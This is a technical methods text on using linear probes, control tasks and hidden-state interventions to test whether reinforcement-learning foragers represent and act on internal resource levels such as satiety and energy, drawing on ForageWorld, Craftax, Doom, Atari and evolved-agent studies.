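Here sign is +1 for positive numbers, −1 for negative numbers and 0 for zero. The agent receives 0.5 per step when all four levels are above 5, and each level below 5 reduces this by 0.2. An agent with two levels below 5 therefore still receives 0.1, although Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe the reward as positive only when all four levels are above the threshold.

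The current reward is the same whether food is at 6 or 9, but the forecast of future reward differs because food at 9 will stay above the threshold for longer. Representing the exact level should therefore help the value estimate. The policy and the value estimate both read from the same recurrent layer of 512 units, so finding the food level encoded in that layer would not show that the policy used it. Trained agents slept on about a quarter of steps, always with low energy, but the rules forbid sleep above 50% energy, so this pattern doesn't show whether the agent responds to tiredness.

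Memory matters in ForageWorld. Agents without a recurrent layer got stuck in local loops and died much sooner, and agents with a 64-unit recurrent layer did worse than those with the full 512 units. To find out what the 512-unit layer encoded, Simmons-Edler and colleagues used ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. The penalty helps because some units stayed inactive for whole episodes. With a separate decoder for each time offset, they could predict the agent's position relative to its starting point better than chance, up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and the future. They could not decode position relative to the agent's own body.

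This apparent map depended on an auxiliary training objective, in which the agents also had to output their own position and the learning algorithm corrected their errors. When Simmons-Edler and colleagues removed this objective, decoding of position fell to chance. Agents trained without it also did worse in large arenas, so knowing their position would have been useful to them, but training on the ordinary foraging reward alone didn't produce a representation of position that a linear decoder could find.

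A researcher who adds an objective that makes the agent report its food level will probably find a cleaner representation of it, but the added objective will have produced that representation. The position result in ForageWorld also shows that usefulness alone isn't enough reason to expect a variable to be linearly decodable.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues did not decode food, drink, energy or health in the main study or in its appendix, where they decoded only position. In an analysis of behaviour, they sorted the agent's movements into short, medium and long range and found that food level was among the main predictors of switches between them. But an agent that has just eaten is both well fed and close to cows, where short movements make sense whatever its food level. They also modelled 7,978 choices about which food patch to revisit, using seven features such as how many cows the agent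 had seen there and how often it had met predators. The features did not include the agent's own food level, so the model can't show whether hungry agents tolerate more predators to get more cows.

The recordings include the hidden state, all four levels, and their countdown timers at every step, so someone could run the missing probes without training a new agent. The timers would be the better target, since Craftax displays the food level but not the timers.

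### Other survival worlds

| Environment | What the agent sees of its levels | What earns reward | Main drawback for probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery task (Yoshida) | Which of 20 bands the charge is in | Staying near a charge of 60 | The learner is a table, with no activations |
| Hunger and sickness (Cho and colleagues) | True values on the first step only | 1 point per step survived | The network has a slot built for the two levels |
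| Crafter (Hafner) | Levels drawn in the image | New achievements and changes in health | Slow, and the agent must learn to read the picture |
| Craftax-Classic (Matthews and colleagues) | Levels as input numbers | As in Crafter | The gauge is an input unless the researcher removes it |
| ForageWorld (Simmons-Edler and colleagues) | Levels as input numbers | Levels above 5 | The policy and value estimate share a recurrent layer |

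Yoshida's task is the simplest. The agent moves around a 3 × 3 grid, its battery loses 1 point per step and each meal adds 5. The chance of surviving a step is e^(−(E − 60)²/1000), where E is the charge. Apart from a penalty for eating poison, the reward is the logarithm of that chance, −(E − 60)²/1000, which is the squared drive of homeostatic theory with its sign reversed and a set point of 60. The agent has about a 20% chance of surviving a step at a charge of either 20 or 100, so overeating can kill it as well as hunger. The trained agent kept its charge near 60 and ate no poison. The learner stores a value for each combination of observation and action in a table, so it has no internal representation to probe, but the same task with a small recurrent network would be a way to try out the whole procedure with little compute.

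Crafter gives its agent a 64 × 64 image with the resource levels drawn below the map. If a probe fails to find the food level in this agent, the agent may not have learned to read that part of the image. Craftax-Classic has the same rules but avoids this problem by giving the levels as numbers, and it runs about 250 times faster. An agent can train in it for a billion steps in under an hour on one graphics card and reach about 90% of the maximum reward. The full Craftax is a poor choice for a first study because it is much harder. Matthews and colleagues' agents made little progress in it, and a weak agent may fail a test of motivation because it doesn't know how to get food.

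The full game has arrows, so it can be used to study ammunition. However, Craftax encodes the number of arrows n as √n/10, so 4 arrows become 0.2 and 16 become 0.4. This encoding alone may make a linear probe for the arrow count do worse than one for its square root, regardless of how the agent values arrows.

Craftax-Classic looks like the best environment to start with, combined with a recurrent actor, a separate critic and a penalty for dying. The four levels are separate entries in the agent's input, so a researcher can show them on the first step and blank them afterwards, as Cho and colleagues did.

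### Separating the level from what moves with it

Every episode of Yoshida's task starts at a charge of 60. Until the first meal, the charge is exactly 60 minus the number of steps, so a probe that detected only elapsed time would get a perfect score. Metoyer's agents have the same problem, since all three of their needs start every episode at 0.5.

Random starting levels largely fix this. Suppose the charge starts anywhere between 20 and 100 with equal probability. Over the first 20 steps, before any meals, the starting levels contribute a variance of 80²/12, or about 533, and elapsed time adds 20²/12, or about 33. Time then explains only about 6% of the variation in charge, instead of all of it. Cho and colleagues drew starting hunger and sickness at random from eleven values between 0 and 0.5.

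If the level is hidden, randomising its starting value mostly prevents the agent from working out its current level from time and meals, as it could with a fixed start. Showing the agent the level once, at the start, avoids this. Random starts should also be part of training. Otherwise the agent will meet strange combinations for the first time during the test, such as being starved at step 1, and its behaviour will be hard to interpret. It makes sense to hold back a few combinations of level and food source to test later whether a need carries over to something new.

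Clamping the level in the simulator separates it from time more completely. If the agent can see its gauge and the researcher holds food at 5 for 500 steps, a probe whose reading drifts downwards is picking up time or something else that builds up. If the gauge is hidden, the agent can't tell that its food has stopped falling, so a good internal estimate should keep falling and jump whenever the agent eats, even though the true level never moves. A signal that only tracked time would fall without the jumps.

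Agents tend to be full near food and empty far from it, so separating food level from position requires a different method. The whole state of a Craftax game is a single object in memory, so a researcher can copy it, change only the food level and run both versions from the same position. For a recurrent agent, both runs should start with the same hidden state, and the food gauge must be visible for at least one step so that the agent can detect the change.

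Recent success in finding food is the hardest thing to separate from the food level, since a well-fed agent has usually just eaten. In Cho and colleagues' world the two are nearly inseparable, because any meal sets hunger to 0. In Yoshida's world a meal adds only 5 points, so two agents that ate on the same step can have very different levels. Researchers can separate the two further by sometimes raising the level without a meal, or by letting the agent eat something that doesn't raise it. In both cases the gauge stays visible to the agent so that it can notice what happened to its level.

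The four levels in Crafter also affect one another. An agent with no food loses health, and health recovers only when the agent isn't hungry, thirsty or tired. A probe meant to detect hunger could therefore detect injury instead. Drawing the starting levels independently, and holding the other three fixed while one varies, prevents this.

### What to log

Simmons-Edler and colleagues logged more than thirty variables at each step, which is a good model. For a study of need states, the record should include:

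- The true value of every level and of any hidden timer behind it.
- What the gauge showed, which may differ from the true level when the researcher blanks or alters it.
- The starting levels, the random seed, and every clamp or unearned change in food.
- The activations of the actor and the critic separately, including the hidden state before and after each update.
- The probability of every available action. An agent may become more inclined to eat as it gets hungrier while still choosing to walk.
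- The value estimate, and the reward split by source.
- The number of steps since the episode began and since the last meal, along with recent reward.
- The agent's position and its distance from food, water and danger. Simmons-Edler and colleagues couldn't record the exact locations of all lakes, trees and rocks, which limited what they could say about navigation.
- The cause of each change in a level, and how the episode ended. Starving and walking into lava both count as death, but they suggest very different things about what the agent was doing.
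- Copies of the agent from throughout training. ForageWorld agents stayed near their starting point early on and changed their behaviour abruptly after about 20,000 training iterations, so it would be useful to know whether a representation of food appeared before, during or after that change.
- Saved game states with the matching hidden states, so that later experiments can restart from the same moment with only one thing changed.

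## Reading a resource level out of the network

A linear probe for the Doom forager's satiety multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, then adds the products and a constant b. In the formulas below, h is the hidden state at one frame and y is the true satiety at that frame.

### Fitting the probe

1. Run the trained agent for a few hundred episodes with varied starting levels. At every step, save the activations of the layer under study and the true resource level.
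2. Set whole episodes aside for testing, perhaps one in five.
3. Rescale each activation so that it has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the remaining episodes.
4. Fit the probe on those episodes, keeping a few back to choose the penalty λ described below.
5. Score the finished probe once on the test episodes.
6. Repeat the procedure on agents trained from other random seeds.

For a level measured in points, the usual probe is ridge regression, which chooses the weights w and the constant b to minimise

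Σ (yᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

The first term adds up the squared errors over the training frames. The second, λ times the sum of the squared weights, penalizes large weights. If two units carry almost the same signal, a fit with no penalty may give one a weight of +1,000 and the other −999. These weights work on the training frames but predict poorly as soon as the two units differ slightly.

For a yes-or-no question, such as whether satiety is below 40, the usual choice is logistic regression. Here y is 1 when satiety is low and 0 otherwise, and the probe outputs a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−(w·h + b))). The fit minimises

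−Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖w‖²

This makes confident mistakes expensive. Giving a 99% probability of low satiety to a well-fed agent costs 4.6, while giving it 60% costs 0.9.

Step 2 matters because satiety changes by only half a point from one frame to the next, and the hidden state may barely change either. If a researcher picks test frames at random, nearly every one has a near-duplicate in the training set, and the probe can score well by recognising the episode. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, faced the same problem with language models, where states within one chain of reasoning are strongly correlated. They split their data by question, so that no probe was tested on a chain used to train it. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*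 (2026) describes a similar precaution for a drone-navigation agent, with ridge probes fitted on 250 simulation seeds and tested on 250 others. ForageWorld's decoders were tested less strictly, since their training and test frames came from the same episodes.

Step 6 guards against flukes in one network. Two networks trained from different seeds may use different units for the same job, so probe weights fitted to one usually won't work on the other. The simplest solution is to fit a separate probe to each network and report the spread of scores. If the features mean the same thing in every network, as action probabilities do, fitting the probe on some networks and scoring it on others is a stricter test.

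A linear probe can also miss information that a network is using. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a small transformer with a nonlinear output stage on division modulo 97. In some runs, the network got about 95% of the answers right, while a linear probe on the same activations got about 20%. In other runs, the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded too. So a failed linear probe doesn't prove that a food level is absent. A small nonlinear probe is also worth trying, though it needs the extra control described below.

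### Three ways to score it

R² compares the probe's squared errors with those from always guessing the average level:

R² = 1 − Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here ŷ is the probe's prediction and ȳ is the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that does no better than always predicting the average scores 0. The score can be negative on new data.

R² depends on how much the level varies as well as on how good the probe is. Suppose the mean squared error is 25, so the probe typically misses by about 5 points. If satiety is spread evenly from 0 to 100, its variance is about 833 and R² is 0.97. An agent that is good at feeding itself might stay between 80 and 100, where the variance is about 33 and the same errors give an R² of only 0.25. Mean absolute error, the average size of the miss in points, doesn't have this problem, so it makes sense to report both.

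ROC-AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a probe answers a yes-or-no question. It is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen "yes" frame than to a randomly chosen "no" frame. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

ROC-AUC is most useful when one answer is rare. In the foraging task from *Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability*, by Frederick Haves, energy was low on only about 10% of the sampled steps. A probe that always output "not low" would be right about 90% of the time, but its ROC-AUC would be 0.5. ROC-AUC measures only how well the probe orders the steps, so a probe whose readings were all 10 points too high could still score 1.

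### How a clock can score well

Take a forager whose satiety starts at 100 and falls by 0.5 per frame. In half of its episodes it eats nothing, and in the other half it eats one 20-point meal at frame 60. A researcher records frames 1 to 160 and fits a probe. Suppose that the network knows nothing about food and carries only the time since the episode began. The best the probe can do is predict the average satiety at each frame:

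| Frame | Satiety, no meal | Satiety, one meal | Prediction from time alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 80 | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| 120 | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| 160 | 20 | 40 | 30 |

This probe gets an R² of 0.86 and a mean absolute error of about 6 points. Its ROC-AUC for detecting satiety below 40 is 0.93. Satiety is that low only after frame 120 of the episodes without a meal. Of every 280 frames when satiety isn't that low, 240 come at frame 120 or earlier, and the clock ranks all of them correctly. The other 40 come late in the episodes with a meal, and the clock ranks those correctly half the time, so the ROC-AUC is (240 + 20)/280, or about 0.93. On these scores alone, the agent would appear to be tracking its satiety.

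The researcher can detect this mistake by comparing frames with equal elapsed time. At frame 140, satiety is 30 in the episodes without a meal and 50 in the others. A probe that reads satiety should give readings that differ by 20 points, while the clock gives 40 in both. The researcher can turn this comparison into a score by replacing the overall average ȳ in the formula for R² with the average satiety at each frame. The clock's R² then drops from 0.86 to 0. Its ROC-AUC, computed at any single frame after 120, drops to 0.5.

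A network could pass this test by storing only the time and whether the agent has eaten, since those two facts determine satiety in this example. Varying the meals makes the test harder. If the meal at frame 60 is sometimes 10 points and sometimes 30, satiety at frame 140 is 40 or 60, even though the agent has eaten once, at the same time, in both cases. If a 20-point meal comes sometimes at frame 60 and sometimes at frame 100, satiety at frame 140 is 50 either way, so the readings should match. A signal that tracked only how recently the agent ate would differ between the two cases.

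Even then, the probe may be doing part of the calculation itself. Satiety here is 100, minus half the frame number, plus the food eaten. If the network stores the time and the total food separately and never combines them, a linear probe can still combine them and predict satiety very accurately.

Because satiety is capped at 100, meals eaten near the cap offer a partial check on whether a probe is just adding up time and food. After a 20-point meal at a satiety of 95, such a probe would read 15 points too high for some time. The Doom foragers that wasted food would have produced many such episodes.

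### Controls

Each control runs the same procedure with one thing changed, and each rules out a different mistake.

| Control | False conclusion it blocks |
|---|---|
| Fit the probe to the agent's raw input | "The network worked out its food level", when it copied the gauge |
| Fit the probe to elapsed time alone | "The network tracks food", when it tracks time |
| Fit the probe to an untrained network given the same observations | "Training produced this representation", when random weights would preserve the information anyway |
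| Shuffle the labels | "The activations carry a signal", when the probe has fitted noise |
| Give the probe an arbitrary task to learn | "The network encodes the level", when the probe is flexible enough to learn almost anything |

The raw-input control can mislead when the input is an image. If a gauge shows its level as a digit, a linear probe on the pixels may be unable to read it, even though the agent's first few layers read it easily. The probe would then score higher on the network's activations than on the pixels even if the agent only recognizes the digit and has no memory of the level, so blanking the gauge is a safer control.

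If the researcher shuffles the satiety values across all the frames, the downward trend disappears too, so a probe that reads only elapsed time will score far above the shuffled control. Swapping whole satiety records between episodes keeps the trend. In the example above, a probe fitted to swapped records would still score about 0.86, and a real satiety probe has to beat that score.

The arbitrary, or control, task comes from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019), which studied whether a language model's activations encode parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 tags used for parts of speech, and kept that label wherever the word appeared. These labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words. They called the difference in accuracy between the real task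 and the control task "selectivity".

Their linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones. Its accuracy on the real tags is therefore weak evidence about the language model, because the probe could learn nearly any labelling. With the hidden layer cut to 10 units, the probe scored 80.6% on the random tags and still scored 97.2% on the real ones. Dropout, a popular way to restrain probes by randomly switching off some of their inputs during training, didn't reliably improve selectivity.

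For an agent on a fixed map, a researcher could assign each square a random number from 0 to 100 and train the probe to predict the number of the agent's current square. A probe that predicts these numbers accurately can memorise places. It could also predict satiety accurately by memorising places, since agents tend to be full near food.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes the property, which is probably too generous. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random control task doesn't resemble language, since a word like "love" must always be a noun or always a verb, and the best strategy is to memorise the labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the control task fell substantially when a randomly initialised model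 replaced the trained one, which shouldn't happen if the control measures only the probe. Low selectivity is a good reason to distrust a large probe, but high selectivity doesn't prove that a small probe has found a real representation. For a single number like satiety, a penalised linear probe is the sensible default.

### Flags and oxygen

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained recurrent agents to play capture the flag in a version of the shooter Quake III Arena. To find out what the agents' hidden states contained, they wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as "Do I have the flag?". They asked each question about five moments, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future, which made 200 targets. They fitted a logistic probe to each target, using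 4.5 million game situations, and tested it on held-out episodes.

The probe detected whether both flags were lying loose away from their bases with a ROC-AUC of 0.91, against 0.70 for an agent trained by simpler self-play. Jaderberg and colleagues also probed an untrained agent and copies of the main agent from throughout its training. Information about the agent's own base appeared first, then information about the opponents' base and picking up the flag, and later information about tagging and the teammate's situation. Early in training, this information was spread over many units, but by about 200,000 games a single unit indicated whether the agent's teammate was holding the flag.

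These comparisons show that training mattered, but not how much of the information came from memory, because the screen displays the status of the flags and the researchers report no probe on the raw screen. Their sensitivity analysis suggests that the display contributed. One unit that signalled whether an opponent held a flag was sensitive to the opponent carrying it, then to the on-screen display once that opponent had been tagged and the flag returned.

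The display also shows the player's shield, the closest thing in the game to a health level, but the results that Jaderberg and colleagues discuss are about flags, bases, tagging and teammates. Their time offsets would be less informative for food. Unless the agent has eaten in the last 20 frames, its satiety 20 frames ago was its current satiety plus 10, so only the frames around meals would test its memory.

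In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) used the source code of 22 Atari games to find where each game stores its important variables. They labelled 308 of these variables, including the number of lives remaining and a resource level, the oxygen meter in the submarine game Seaquest. Most of the paper concerns networks that learn from images without reward, but an appendix reports probes of agents trained for 50 million steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

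The researchers scored the probes with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how often a probe's answers are right with how many of the true cases it finds. Averaged over the games, probes scored 0.27 on the trained agents' features and 0.38 on those of a network of the same design with random weights. Always guessing the most common value scored 0.11. Probes did worse on the trained features than on the random ones in 20 of the 22 games, including Seaquest, where they scored 0.50 on the trained features and 0.64 on the random ones.

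Without the untrained network for comparison, 0.27 against 0.11 would have looked like modest evidence that the agents had learned to represent the state of the game. The variables were harder to read linearly after training, probably because random layers scramble an image without losing much of it, while training discards whatever doesn't help with choosing actions or predicting reward. Anand and colleagues call the result preliminary, and it doesn't show that the agents had no use for the variables.

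The published score for Seaquest averages over all the labelled variables in the game, so it does not show whether the agent represented its oxygen. Even a separate score for oxygen would have been a poor measure, because each probe chose among 256 separate values, and an answer of 41 when the true value was 40 counted as no better than an answer of 200. Ridge regression scored by mean absolute error would count 41 as a much smaller error than 200.

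Oxygen in *Seaquest* also tracks elapsed time, since it falls at a constant rate until the submarine surfaces, according to the Farama Foundation's page on the game. *OCAtari* (2023), a later tool for labelling Atari games, can supply the value of the oxygen bar, but a researcher would still have to alter the oxygen directly to separate it from the time since the last refill.

A network can easily end up representing mostly the clock, as happened in Boxing, another game in the Anand study. The screen shows a countdown, and one method of learning without reward produced features that scored 0.79 for the clock and below 0.2 for the position of either boxer.

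### Low energy in a small foraging world

Haves applied probes directly to an energy level. The agents move on a 7 × 7 grid with three resources and three threats, for at most 40 steps. At each step they receive seven numbers, including their energy and the fraction of the episode that has passed. They also receive a "trace", a fading record of recent observations. Some agents are ordinary recurrent networks, and others are spiking networks, whose units build up charge and fire. In the spiking networks, the energy level also adjusts how easily the units fire. Haves trained agents from 20 seeds and grouped the data by seed, so that no probe was tested on a seed it had been trained on.

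| What the probe could use | ROC-AUC for low energy |
|---|---|
| The full observation | 1.00 |
| Internal dynamics | 0.952 |
| Internal dynamics, explicit energy features removed | 0.927 |
| Core network state, explicit energy features removed | 0.886 |
| The trace alone | 0.798 |
| Action preferences | 0.682 |
| The observation without energy | 0.663 |

Haves concludes from the 0.927 that information about energy is spread through the agents' internal dynamics and not confined to one explicit channel. That seems right, but the experiment can't show that the agents worked out their energy for themselves. Haves removed the energy features from the probe's data, but the agents still saw their energy at every step, so their hidden units could have carried copies of that input.

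Episode progress was also an input, so the hidden state might have tracked elapsed time. The last row of the table is evidence against elapsed time as the whole explanation, because the observation without energy still includes episode progress, along with the directions to food and danger, yet reaches only 0.663. Elapsed time predicted energy much less well here than in the constructed example, presumably because meals and threats kept changing the agents' energy. However, a combination of elapsed time and remembered meals could do much better than 0.663, and the probe could not distinguish that combination from a copy of the energy input.

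The agents' action preferences predicted low energy little better than the observation without energy did. This suggests that energy was easy to read from inside the network but had only a small effect on what the agents did. Haves's perturbations of the trained agents also suggest this. Disabling the built-in link between energy and firing lowered the success rate by about 4 percentage points, while removing the spiking units' ability to hold charge between steps lowered it by 45 points on average. Switching off the sensor for contact with food lowered it by 37 points, erasing the trace by 31 and resetting the memory at every step by 21. An agent succeeded only if it ate all three resources, touched threats fewer than three times and wasted few attempts at eating.

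Replacing the energy reading with a neutral value lowered the success rate by 0.8 points and slightly raised average reward. The effect may be small because an agent has 40 steps to eat everything on the grid, so heading for the nearest food is usually the right move whether its energy is low or high. Still, success rates are a coarse measure, and an agent could change its route or take more risks when its energy is low without succeeding more or less often. The agents may also have relied on an estimate from memory once the reading was replaced.

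A further probe could show where the 0.927 came from. Haves reports that neutralising the energy reading lowered the ROC-AUC for predicting future events by 0.021, but gives no figure for low energy. If the score for true energy fell towards 0.66 with the reading neutralised, the hidden state had mostly been copying the reading. If it stayed near 0.9, the agents had been keeping their own estimate. A new probe should be fitted to the neutralised episodes, as *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* recommends for interrupted flights, because an old probe can fail on unfamiliar activations even when they still contain the information.

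## Testing whether behaviour depends on the stored level

Sokoloski and colleagues trained recurrent agents to forage in Doom. These agents carried information about their satiety, which they never observed, yet they wasted more food than agents without memory. Testing whether such an agent acts on its stored level requires changing the stored level and observing how the agent behaves.

### Foragers that kept eating when full

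Each forager saw the field as a 160 × 120 colour image, which several image-processing layers reduced to a short list of numbers. Some designs also received the exact satiety as an input. In the recurrent designs, this information then passed into a layer of 128 units that carried its activations from one decision to the next. The memoryless designs had an ordinary layer instead. At each decision, the forager chose a heading (left, right or centre) and a speed (forward, backward or stationary). Sokoloski and colleagues trained every design three times on each of four versions of the task, in which food and poison looked like coloured apples, striped patches, handwritten digits or small photographs.

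The researchers then recorded 100,000 frames and fitted linear regressions to predict the value estimate from current satiety and the number of frames until the forager next ate, which can be counted afterwards from the recording. In memoryless foragers without the satiety input, the time until the next meal predicted the value estimate well. In memoryless foragers with the input, the two predictors together explained about three quarters of the variation. They explained a moderate share in the recurrent foragers, whose estimates apparently also depended on other features of the task. The regressions did not control for elapsed time, so part of the link with satiety in the recurrent foragers could come from the network tracking time.

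The waste figures are hard to interpret because waste depends on how full a forager is when it eats, as well as on its decisions. Sokoloski and colleagues found that foragers wasted less food on the harder versions of the task, presumably because they were hungrier when they ate. Recurrent foragers survived longer than memoryless ones on all four versions, so they were probably fuller at their next meal and could have wasted more food while making the same decisions. Better evidence is that foragers without the satiety input stood still much less, whether or not they had a memory.

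Perhaps the recurrent foragers didn't wait because their estimate of satiety was too rough. A forager that can't tell 80 from 95 has little to gain from waiting. Or the estimate may have been good enough but had no connection to the choice of action. The recordings can't show which explanation is right, but the design of the network makes the second quite plausible.

The value estimate has to depend on satiety because the reward equals satiety. Ignoring discounting, a forager at satiety s that never ate again would collect about s² points before it died, or 6,400 from 80 and 1,600 from 40. The value estimate and the action choice are both weighted sums of the same 128 activations, so learning to predict reward could make those activations encode satiety even if the forager's actions never depended on it.

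The forager's action depends on six scores, three for heading and three for speed. Only the differences within each set of three matter, so four numbers determine all the action probabilities. At least 124 of the hidden state's 128 dimensions can therefore change without immediately affecting the action. Satiety could be stored entirely in those dimensions and still contribute to the value estimate. It might still affect later actions, because each hidden state helps produce the next one, so an experimenter who changes the hidden state needs to follow the forager for many frames afterwards.

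### Changing the level inside the agent

The simplest intervention changes the resource level the agent observes without changing the network. If the agent observes a scene x and a food level e, the researcher replaces (x, e) with (x, ē), where ē is a false level held fixed while the agent acts. This shows whether behaviour depends on the observed level, but not which internal variable is responsible, and it can't be used on an agent that doesn't receive the level as an input.

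Clamping units goes inside the network. The researcher picks the units that seem to carry the level and holds each at a chosen value:

h′ᵢ = cᵢ for each chosen unit i

Levels often lie along a direction that involves many units at once. For a direction v of length 1, the amount of it in the hidden state is v·h, and the researcher can set that amount to c while leaving everything at right angles to it unchanged:

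h′ = h + (c − v·h) v

In ablation, c is set to a value that carries no information about the current level. The average of v·h over many frames is usually a better choice than zero. If a unit runs from 0 in a full agent to 1 in a starving one, setting it to zero marks the agent as full instead of removing information about its food level.

A swap takes the value from another run, which saves the researcher from having to choose it. Suppose a well-fed agent has hidden state h_A and a hungry agent in the same scene has h_B. Then

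h′ = h_A + [v·(h_B − h_A)] v

gives the well-fed agent the hungry agent's value along v and keeps the rest. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, describe a more general version for variables that occupy several directions. It converts the hidden state to new coordinates with an invertible matrix W, replaces the coordinates that hold the variable and converts back:

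h′ = W⁻¹[(I − D)W h_A + D W h_B]

Here I is the identity matrix and D is a matrix of zeros with a 1 on the diagonal for every coordinate to be replaced.

Researchers can also swap the whole hidden state, but then it is unclear which part mattered. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) reports that its agents normally took about 250 steps to settle into good behaviour in a new episode. Starting them with a hidden state from an agent that had already settled cut this to about 50. To narrow down the cause, the researchers randomised only the dimensions that a correlation analysis had picked out, and the time went back to about 250. A hidden state copied from a hungry forager would also include its memory of where it had been, so swapping only the food direction is safer.

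Steering, in the same notation, is

h′ = h + αv

Adding αv at every step can go wrong in a recurrent network. If the network keeps a fraction r of any change from one step to the next, the repeated pushes build up to αv/(1 − r). With r = 0.95, that is twenty times the intended push. Clamping avoids this problem because it sets the value afresh at each step. If the agent has no gauge, the number of steps for which a single push has an effect shows how well the network maintains the level. If the agent has a gauge, the next observation may overwrite the push.

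### Reading directions and steering directions

The obvious choice for v is the probe's own weights. If a probe reads satiety as w·h + b, then the smallest change that makes it read y* is

h′ = h + (y* − w·h − b) w/‖w‖²

This always changes the reading, but it may not change the hidden state the way a real change in satiety would.

Suppose a forager's network has a unit A whose activation is hunger plus the brightness of the scene, and a unit B whose activation is brightness alone. The best probe for hunger is A − B, because subtracting B cancels the brightness. Steering along the probe's direction to raise its reading by 1 adds 0.5 to A and subtracts 0.5 from B. Without steering, the activations would change this way if hunger rose by 1 and the scene became 0.5 darker, so any change in behaviour might be a response to the darkness. When only hunger rises by 1, A rises by 1 and B stays the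 same. The right direction for steering is therefore A alone, even though A alone is a worse probe.

The usual way to find such a direction is to subtract averages:

v = (average h when satiety is low) − (average h when satiety is high)

For a graded level, a researcher can instead fit a line predicting each unit's activation from satiety and use the slopes as v. One unit of α then corresponds to one point of satiety, so α = −40 adds the change that normally goes with losing 40 points. Both versions also pick up anything that varies with satiety, such as nearness to food. To avoid this when the agent has a gauge, the researcher can run the same saved moment at two food levels and average the differences between the resulting hidden states. If the agent has no gauge, each pair of hidden states has to come from different meal histories that end in the same scene.

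Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how far apart the two kinds of direction are in three language models. They defined a continuous family of directions

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference between the average activations for two classes of text, such as true and false answers, and Σ describes how activations vary within each class. With a small λ, the direction avoids whatever varies for other reasons, as A − B does. With a very large λ, it becomes the plain difference in averages. They compared the directions at equal side effects, measured by how much each push changed the models' next-word predictions on unrelated sentences.

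The best probes had a ROC-AUC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in averages. But when steering for truthfulness, a push near the best probing direction moved the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as far as a push along the difference in averages. For positive and negative reviews, the two directions steered about equally well, and in the main experiment a direction between them steered better than either.

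The best layer for probing can also differ from the best layer for steering. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) studied emotions in models that handle text, sound and images. In one model, probes did best on the last of 28 layers, but adding a joy direction there raised the joy score of the model's writing by only 0.02, the same as adding a random direction. Adding the joy direction at four earlier layers raised the score by 0.55. Wang and colleagues describe this as a 26-fold gap, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because it sets four injections against one. A single injection at an earlier layer raised the score by 0.15, with a confidence interval that just included zero.

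Probe weights sometimes work well. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), adding them to a game-playing agent's memory made it take a longer route, chosen by the researchers, in up to 98.8% of trials. Probe weights are therefore worth trying, but one failed push along them doesn't show that an agent ignores its food level. Trying the difference in averages at several layers takes little extra work.

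### Two units in an evolved forager

Chaturvedi and colleagues did change a stored level inside a forager. Their foragers are discs 10 units across that move over a plane and drain resource from 400 patches. Each has nine rays that detect the distance of whatever lies ahead and how much resource it holds. It also receives its own stored resource, the latest change in that store and its current movement. A network of 40 units turns this into a speed and a rate of turning. At each step the units' activations z change according to

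z ← z + Δt κ (tanh(Jz + Eo − b) − z)

where o is the observation, J and E are tables of weights, b is a set of constants and Δt is the length of a step. Each unit moves part of the way towards a target between −1 and +1, at a speed set by its own κ.

An evolutionary algorithm found the weights. In each of 2,000 generations, it created 300 variants of the network, put one in each of 300 foragers and let them compete for 5,000 steps. A variant's score was the resource its forager held at the end, averaged over eight runs. The algorithm used no value estimate, so if these units carry information about the food level, it can't be a by-product of learning to predict reward, whereas in the Doom foragers it could be.

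When Chaturvedi and colleagues removed all the patches, ten trained foragers gathered into a group, with an average distance of about 17 units to the nearest neighbour. When the foragers could not sense one another, they stayed about 36 units apart. They may gather because another forager is a sign of food nearby. The researchers then clamped the input that reports stored resource. Foragers with a low reading drew together faster and ended up closer than those with a high one, so the behaviour depended on the reported level.

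To find which units carried this effect, the researchers ran a single forager with its level held at 10, 20, 30 and 40. Most units stayed close to +1 or −1, but units 30 and 34 moved steadily towards +1 as the level fell. The researchers then placed a second forager, frozen in position, 50 distance units straight ahead of the first. In some runs they clamped units 30 and 34 at 1.0, their value at level 10, and in others they left them free. They counted the first forager as having arrived when it was less than 10 distance units from the second.

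| True level of stored resource | Arrival with units clamped to "depleted" | Arrival with units free |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Step 86 | Step 1,411 |
| 25 | Step 507 | Step 3,192 |
| 30 | Step 627 | Step 8,476 |
| 35 | Step 709 | Not within 10,000 steps |

The clamp had a large effect at every level. At a true level of 35, a forager that never reached its neighbour without the clamp reached it in 709 steps with it. This is evidence that the stored level affects behaviour.

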